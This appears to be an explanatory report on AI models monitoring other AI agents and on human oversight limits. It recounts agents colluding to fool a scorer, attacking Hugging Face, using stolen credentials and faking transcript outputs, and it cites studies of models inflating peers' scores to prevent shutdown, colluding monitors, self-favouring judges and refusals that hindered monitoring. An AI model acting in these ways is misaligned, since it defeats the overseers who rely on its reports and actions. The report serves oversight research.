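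*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Over that year, monitors had therefore largely closed the gap on reward hacking but improved little on sandbagging. One likely reason is that some transcripts don't contain enough evidence for any monitor to detect sandbagging. METR expects that detecting real sandbagging may require comparing a model's performance across many tasks.

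The improvement on reward hacking could be somewhat exaggerated. METR had published 7,179 of the transcripts, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. Both sets of results may also overstate how well monitors would detect an agent that was trying to hide. METR made only basic attempts to get its agents to conceal their actions, and thinks models could become much better at it.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that rewording the prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Refusals are a practical problem because a monitor has to read material that resembles misconduct. If software treated a refusal as "nothing found", it would clear transcripts the monitor had refused to examine.

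Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate doesn't require every flag to be right, because one can correct for the monitor's known error rates:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the shop's case, the monitor flags 5.075% of transcripts, and the formula gives (5.075% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But this works only if the shop knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the false-alarm rate were 5.1% and the shop assumed 5%, it would estimate a base rate of 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. With a true base rate of 10%, the same mistake would raise the estimate only to 10.1%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds much better for common misconduct than for rare misconduct.

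People can improve the estimate for rare misconduct without reviewing every flag. If the shop's staff reviewed a random 1,000 of the 50,750 flags, they would expect to find about 16 real cases. Finding 16 would put the total among all the flags at roughly 450 to 1,300. The review would take 83 hours instead of 4,200, but it would leave most of the real cases unidentified.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

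An incident in July 2026 tested the use of AI analysts on a much larger and more confusing record. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the software that scored their work. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn more about the scorer.

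METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how people and AI worked together to understand what had happened. The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but depended on OpenAI for the data, the AI model that did the analysis and about $400,000 of credits to run it.

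OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares their total length to 10,000 typical novels. If a novel has 90,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading all the transcripts would take one person 60,000 hours. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would get through 0.3% of the text.

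#### How people and AI divided the work

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then did most of the reading. It searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of conduct, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant steps, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. For each search, another Sol agent read the highest-rated steps and a random selection of others, looked further into some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and tried to check the most important claims themselves.

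This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and reading it became the next bottleneck. The investigators had too little time to make much use of the full results of three of the twelve searches. METR found the write-ups hard to understand and said they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The write-ups were also hard to check because a message or a line of an agent's reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

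AI did better on tasks where the investigators could test the result. For instance, it gave them considerable help in building a method to estimate when each action had happened, which the transcripts didn't show. The method estimated these times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, though errors could reach several hours where known times were scarce. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the estimates.

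One especially useful test was a simple check of whether the investigators had all the relevant transcripts. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They sampled messages at random from the message board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It found the agent for only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack, which suggested that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of them. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, and when the investigators repeated the test on 100 messages, they could link 99 to an agent in the set.

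The fuller set changed the account of events considerably. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team learned about several central events only on the third visit. One agent, for example, had coordinated much of the others' work. The investigators had already seen part of its name in messages but thought it referred to a phase of a project.

#### What the AI analysts got wrong

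METR cautions that the AI analysis probably contains errors that nobody caught, that it may have biased the investigators' impressions, and that the analysts could have been deceptive.

The investigators caught quite a few errors, some only after a delay. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine. When the investigators asked an analyst to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

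The AI analysts were also slow to notice that some agents had learned to make their transcripts show false results for commands they ran. An early search for deception missed this completely. A later search designed to find it identified at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed several that the investigators knew of. The false results that METR found were small and obvious tests. More careful falsification would be a serious problem for any monitor or investigator, human or AI, because they all rely on the transcript as a record of what the agent did.

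As for bias, METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent using stolen credentials had submitted a harmful code change with an innocent-looking description. The Sol analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the agents' own unauthorised message board. The second AI check made the account less accurate, and because both analysts were the same model, they may have shared the same weakness.

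The possibility that Sol was being deceptive was harder to dismiss than usual because Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. It accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity, and an internal OpenAI research model accounted for nearly all the rest. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. METR was also concerned that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another misbehave might make Sol more inclined to cover for them.

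Safety measures also interfered with the analysis, as they may have in Hall and Thompson's test. The transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of Sol for hacking got in the way until OpenAI turned them off for the investigators, which METR describes as crucial. An outside investigator without the developer's cooperation might not have been able to do the same work with this model.

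#### Whether the investigation worked

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written much more useful reports. But it also judges that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. The AI analysts had worse judgement than people but could read far more. METR's experience is a reason for people to read the transcripts themselves when an incident has only ten, but with 1,300 very long ones, they could either rely on AI analysis and check parts of it or leave nearly everything unread.

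Albergotti treats the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to counter dangerous AI, and concludes that it "came up short". This is a fair judgement of the analysts' reliability. But the investigators did reconstruct the overall course of events, and AI did most of the reading that made this possible. The experience counts more against unsupervised AI investigators than against AI investigators whose work people check.

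Greenblatt, who jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", doubts that such checking can keep up. He argues that the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help with it. One investigation can't establish that trend, but he points out reasons later cases might be harder. These agents wrote their messages and reasoning in ordinary language, and they weren't generally much more capable than people. The incident was also smaller than one involving agents that run entire companies would be.

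His comparison of the two groups of AI agents is better supported. The analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, but the agents still weren't easy to understand. Each analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the record, and the analysts seemed to have trouble getting useful work from the helpers they delegated to. So a developer can't assume that an AI model can explain what a thousand copies of a similar model have done together.

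Training might produce better investigators. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted in them. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, and then for cases where there was a planted behaviour to find. The investigator learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

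The researchers got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the investigator raised too many false alarms. With these changes, Haiku scored 72.7 for investigation quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely accused a harmless model. But finding a planted behaviour in one model is much simpler than reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several days. METR's analysts also tended to excuse the agents they studied, while Rosu and Wang's early investigators learned to accuse the models they examined, so training that corrects one of these biases could introduce the other.

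## What has to be true of the AI overseer

An AI overseer can fail in ways other than excusing misconduct or inventing it. Joint oversight depends on five assumptions about the overseer, and a developer can test each one.

| Assumption | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| The overseer is competent at judging. | On cases with known answers, as hard as the real ones, it does little better than a crude rule such as approving everything. |
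| It reports honestly. | Its verdict on the same work changes with who wrote it, what the verdict will lead to, or whether people seem to be watching. |
| It doesn't fail on the same cases as the system it watches. | Its mistakes cluster on the cases that the system also gets wrong. |
| The record it reads is complete and understandable. | A separate log contains actions missing from the transcript, or careful readers can't tell from the transcript what the agent did. |
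| Someone can check the overseer without an endless chain of checkers. | The only evidence that it works comes from another model that nobody has tested. |

### Competence at judging

An overseer doesn't have to be larger than the system it watches. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on correct answers to each task, then had them label examples for models several times their size. The small models averaged 79.2% accuracy after their training, while the large models started at 75.1%. After training on the small models' labels, the large models reached 82.5%, surpassing the small ones. Training on correct answers would have taken them to 86.3%.

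The large models gained most on tasks where their answers had differed most from the small models' answers. This suggests that a small supervisor helps when it has information the larger model lacks, so size alone is a poor predictor of whether a model can judge a particular kind of work.

Those tasks had short, definite answers, which an agent's transcript usually lacks. The nearest equivalent is a set of transcripts that people have reviewed by hand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took this approach with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. It used examples that people had identified to estimate how much cheating the monitor misses, and it treats the amount the monitor finds as a minimum.

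Such a test goes out of date when the developer upgrades the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when the monitor gets more computing time, so the developer can recover some of the lost performance that way. The developer has to run the test again to measure how much.

### Honesty about its own and others' work

A dishonest overseer and an incompetent one can give the same wrong verdict. To tell them apart, a tester can keep the work fixed and change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the stated author.

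*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that leading models tend to rate their own text above other text, even when human annotators consider the two equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more strongly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early tests confused bias with quality, because a model that answers every question better than a weaker one should prefer its own answer every time.

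*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate bias from quality. Strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when a model's own answer was wrong, strong models were more likely than weak ones to prefer it anyway. The bias does harm on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that need an overseer, so it can look harmless when averaged over all questions.

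In *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves* (2026), a model rates the same code change or action from 0 to 10 twice, once with no author given and once labelled as its own earlier work. Because the work is identical, its quality can't explain a difference in the ratings. A developer whose coding agent reviews its own changes could run the same test.

In other experiments, the overseer's verdict has consequences for the model it judges. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that put seven leading models in situations where obeying an instruction would shut down another AI. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models that had to grade others inflated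 the scores of poor performers to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. In some cases, a model altered the scores only when it thought people weren't watching. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting other models.

This shows that models can shield one another without being told to, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use. In the test scenarios, a low score meant shutdown, while a monitor that scores a code change normally has no such reason to be lenient. The motive is also unclear, since a model may be acting out a familiar story about loyal machines. But a false score does the same harm to a developer who relies on it, whatever the motive.

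Models also seem to prefer lenient overseers. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or to human reviewers of different ranks. Even when their instructions required reporting or offered an incentive for it, models made fewer reports to stricter human reviewers and almost none to the most senior rank. Most reports went to the AI monitor and the junior reviewers. An agent that can choose its overseer may therefore choose one less likely to object.

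*Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) is more encouraging. The researchers trained monitors to cover up five kinds of misconduct by a copy of the same model, then trained them on 300 honest reviews of just one kind, reward hacking. The monitors' collusion on the other four kinds fell from 91% to between 16% and 18%. That is about as good as the original models, which had never learned to collude and still missed 18% to 25%. Training on 300 unrelated conversations instead left the rate at 93% for the monitor built on Qwen and 56% for the one built on Llama.

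Collusion that researchers install may be easier to remove than collusion that develops on its own, and the method works only after someone has caught the monitor colluding. An ordinary miss rate can also mislead, since the same model in the experiment missed about a fifth of the misconduct when it was trying and nine tenths when it was colluding. Honesty is hard to confirm when there is no planted fault to look for. METR noticed no lies from its AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation but couldn't rule them out.

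### Mistakes on the same cases

Suppose the online shop has two honest AI reviewers check every code change, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + *r* × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.09*r*

At *r* = 0.6, 6.4% of the bad changes get past both reviewers. Out of 1,000 bad changes, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, but this one catches only 36.

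A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since Shi and colleagues measured that value between the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured about 0.41 between the errors of people and models, which would give a joint miss rate of 4.7%. Both figures come from harder tasks with much higher error rates, so they are only a rough guide for the shop.

For miss rates *p* and *q*, the general formula is

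share that both miss = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

It lets a developer compare an accurate second reviewer with a more independent one. If the shop replaced its second reviewer with one that misses three times as many bad changes (30%) but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first reviewer, the joint miss rate would fall from 6.4% to 5.7%.

#### How alike models are

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

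CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both would pick the right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 3% of the time (30% × 30% × ⅓), so they would agree on 52% of questions. If they instead agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and the maximum is 1. Where possible, the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its top choice.

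Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to about 8,700 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

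This bias needn't involve loyalty. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if that knowledge contains the same error, so a developer can't remove the bias just by forbidding models to grade themselves.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The study used multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, so it may not describe how today's models fail on long tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in another collection of results that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they were more accurate. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

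#### Panels of judges

If two models share many mistakes, a larger panel might seem safer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever the majority of 100 human annotators had chosen. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

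*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

People often disagree about this task, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of a sentence. That explanation is less plausible for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

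*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer, so checking for low confidence may not catch a shared mistake. This is weaker evidence because it comes from 46 questions and one of the comparisons could be due to chance.

Kohli cites a 2024 study in which panels of small, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets. He reconciles this with his own findings by noting that the earlier study compared panels with the average judge, while his compares them with the best one. A panel may therefore still be worthwhile for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

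#### Finding shared mistakes without knowing the answers

Measuring the correlation normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to detect some shared mistakes without them. They asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share a mistake, whichever claim is true.

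Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check exposes six shared mistakes. It can't count the other four, because at least one model rejected the true claim in each. A model could be wrong about every pair and still pass, as long as it never contradicted itself.

The number of mistakes the models shared depended heavily on the material. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. A pair of models that checks facts well could therefore review longer texts poorly.

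### A complete and readable record

Even a competent, honest and independent overseer can judge only what it sees. To test whether a record is complete, someone has to compare it with a separate source, as METR's investigators did when they tried to match messages from the agents' message board to transcripts. The overseer can do little to make the record understandable, because that depends mostly on how the watched model works.

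AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), one of AISI's two major reports on the subject, draws on existing research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities.

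The experts were fairly positive about oversight today. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the May report, states that existing techniques "largely work well" for today's systems. But these techniques depend on properties that nobody has guaranteed: today's models reason in text that people can read, have only a limited ability to game tests, and have internal workings that researchers can partly interpret. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track these properties.

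AISI's December report, by Taylor and colleagues, tracks these properties in tests of new models before release. Many of the properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. A monitor learns less from written reasoning when the model can do the hard part without writing it down.

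Newer models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

OpenAI's results have become less reassuring too. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, didn't noticeably make models harder to monitor at the scale then in use. It also found that longer written reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But in November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models scale up.

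The earlier study tested how well monitors could identify what a model had done, while the later one measured how much a model can solve without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. OpenAI calls these later measures imperfect proxies. They therefore support the claim that monitoring could become harder more strongly than the claim that monitors already catch less.

#### What the experts disagree about

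The experts in the May report disagreed about how much oversight will be lost and how much that would matter. For example, they disagreed about whether designs that let a model reason entirely in its internal states, instead of in text, will replace today's. If they did, monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

They also disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. If so, losing readable reasoning matters less. The answer probably depends on the type of harm, since hiding the agent's reasoning from METR's monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. *Loss of Oversight* treats monitoring actions as a minimum that isn't enough by itself.

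Another dispute is about tests that give a model a staged opportunity to misbehave. Models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to real work. Bad conduct is easier to interpret, but a sceptic can still question whether the model treated the situation as real.

The experts were also divided on whether training models to be honest, or to explain themselves more clearly, would still work in real use. The experiment on colluding monitors offers some evidence that it would, because training on one kind of misconduct carried over to four others. But the researchers measured all five in tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last in real use.

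In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) gives a personal view that oversight is currently "pretty decent" but that this may be the easy stage. This view fits the evidence reasonably well. Overseers can still read most of what they need, but a developer that assumes the same will be true of its next model is taking a risk, and it could measure that risk.

### Stopping the regress

If an AI overseer needs a checker, that checker may need one too. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this, because each new one makes many of the same mistakes. People need a reason to trust the last checker other than another model's approval. Researchers have proposed several possible reasons, and each has a drawback.

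#### Weaker overseers that people understand better

A model that is too limited to plan a deception needs less supervision, so people might reasonably settle on one as the monitor. But it is also less competent, and *Model Organisms of Collusion* notes that a capable agent can act in ways that a weaker monitor can't evaluate. A second copy of the agent would be able to evaluate those actions, but it might cover for the first. The developer has to choose between a monitor that may not understand misconduct and one that may not report it, or pay for both.

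In practice, developers often choose the more capable monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. Giving a weaker monitor more computing time can partly offset its disadvantage, but it also reduces the savings from using a weaker model.

#### Models from different developers

If training gives every copy of one company's model the same hidden fault, an overseer from another company may not have it. For ordinary mistakes, the benefit of using another company's model is small. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8%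 to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

By the formula for joint misses, if two reviewers each miss 10%, the same drop in correlation reduces their joint miss rate only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore do better to measure particular pairs than to assume that different brands make different mistakes.

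Using another company's model may also mean sending that company confidential transcripts. A developer can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so this can bring back the problem of a weaker overseer.

#### Inspecting the model's internals

An overseer can use a tool that reads a model's internal activity instead of relying only on the model's written verdict. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that learns which patterns of activity go with true and false statements. Gorbett and colleagues found that when probes replaced the models' own answers, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, so probing two models didn't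 provide two independent judgments.

A model's internal activity can also help people decide which claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes had accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Among the top tenth, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. On unfamiliar datasets, the detector's chance of ranking a false claim above a true one fell from 82% to about 65% (guessing would give 50%).

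Inspection requires access to the model's internals, which a customer or outside investigator often doesn't have. *Loss of Oversight* describes inspection as a promising fallback that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, although developers have started to use simple probes in some products. Probes also don't end the regress by themselves, because they learn from labelled examples and someone has to know that the labels are right.

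#### Human spot checks

People can end the chain by checking a sample themselves, provided they can judge the cases. This takes many hours when misconduct is rare. In the earlier example, the shop's monitor and second check cleared almost 997,000 transcripts, of which 289 contained misconduct. A person who picked cleared transcripts at random would read about 3,450 for each case of misconduct found, which would take nearly 290 hours at five minutes per transcript.

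Showing that missed cases are uncommon takes less work. If the shop's staff read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the system had cleared and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained misconduct they would recognise. The reading would take 250 hours. But one in 1,000 could still mean almost 1,000 missed cases, which is too many if any of them could be the theft of customer data.

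AI verdicts can reduce the number of cases people must label, but Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits the reduction when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. No method of correcting such a judge's bias can cut the human-labelled data needed by more than half. A developer that would need 1,000 labelled cases without the AI judge still needs at least 500 with it. This limit may well apply when one leading model grades another.

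Planted faults take less work because whoever plants them already knows the answer. If the shop hid 100 bad changes among real changes and its overseer caught 80, the true miss rate for changes like those would probably lie between 13% and 29%. The miss rate for other kinds of misconduct could be very different, so the people who plant the faults have to keep finding new ones the overseer hasn't seen.

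## What joint oversight does to the human overseer

Spot checks and planted faults only work if the people doing the checking can still recognise a fault, and working alongside AI can weaken that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, based on operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires the most skill, but automation has removed the everyday work that would have kept that skill fresh.

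Operators who step in suddenly also know too little about the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. If a monitor alerts an engineer six hours into an agent's task, the engineer is in much the same position.

Four things can go wrong for the human overseer. Seeing the AI's verdict can sway their judgement, frequent harmless requests can turn approval into a reflex, rare faults are easy to overlook, and skills can fade. Skills fade over time, but the other three problems can affect even an expert on their first day.

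### Over-reliance on a displayed verdict

When an AI's verdicts are usually right, checking them rarely changes anything, so people check less. In the rater experiments, people did worse when they saw a wrong AI verdict than when they saw none. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed. Error rates were around 55%, even though the pilots had the information to catch the error.

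People may also search less carefully when they merely expect help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. In another experiment it cites, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for growths in the bowel.

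An overseer of agents can rely too much on information that isn't presented as a verdict. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct because it passed its tests. A reviewer who starts from an AI-written summary runs a similar risk.

### Approval fatigue

An approval request interrupts someone doing other work. If nearly all requests are harmless, approving them unread saves time and almost never causes visible harm. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands suggests that people approve requests unread more often as they receive more of them. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that testers blocked roughly 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers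 who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

People can review an AI's output carefully and still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

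Overseers who approve requests because they are tired can easily appear to trust the system. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approvals of this kind are not evidence of growing confidence, so they would not justify a tool asking for approval less often.

Human review can fail when users approve actions automatically or when a request doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a setup script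 looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are looking for nothing else. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

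The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees agents delete failing tests may therefore still overlook the rare agent that copies customer records.

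Researchers have proposed that people may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, reject a target after looking straight at it, or press "nothing here" out of habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) add mind wandering to these explanations. They had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and asked them after a quarter of the displays whether their mind had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two conditions. Bainbridge had already cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

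These experiments used pictures and letters, so the effect may not carry over to reading transcripts. If it does, it strengthens the case for a second AI check before human review. In the online shop example, that check cut the number of real cases reaching people from 800 to 711 but raised their share of the flags from 1.6% to 23%. If reviewers missed 30% of real cases when these were very rare and 10% when they were common, they would find 560 cases without the second check and 640 with it.

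Only about 0.03% of the transcripts that the shop's system clears contain misconduct, so reviewers who spot-check a sample of them and find nothing may have missed something. A clean sample therefore justifies less confidence than the sampling formula suggests.

### Loss of skill through disuse

Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Automated plants at the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and she worried that the next generation would never have had that experience.

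The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the day. In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

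Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could matter. Even with AI, endoscopists in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

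Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of about 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. That would be closer to over-reliance than to lost ability, and might be easier to reverse.

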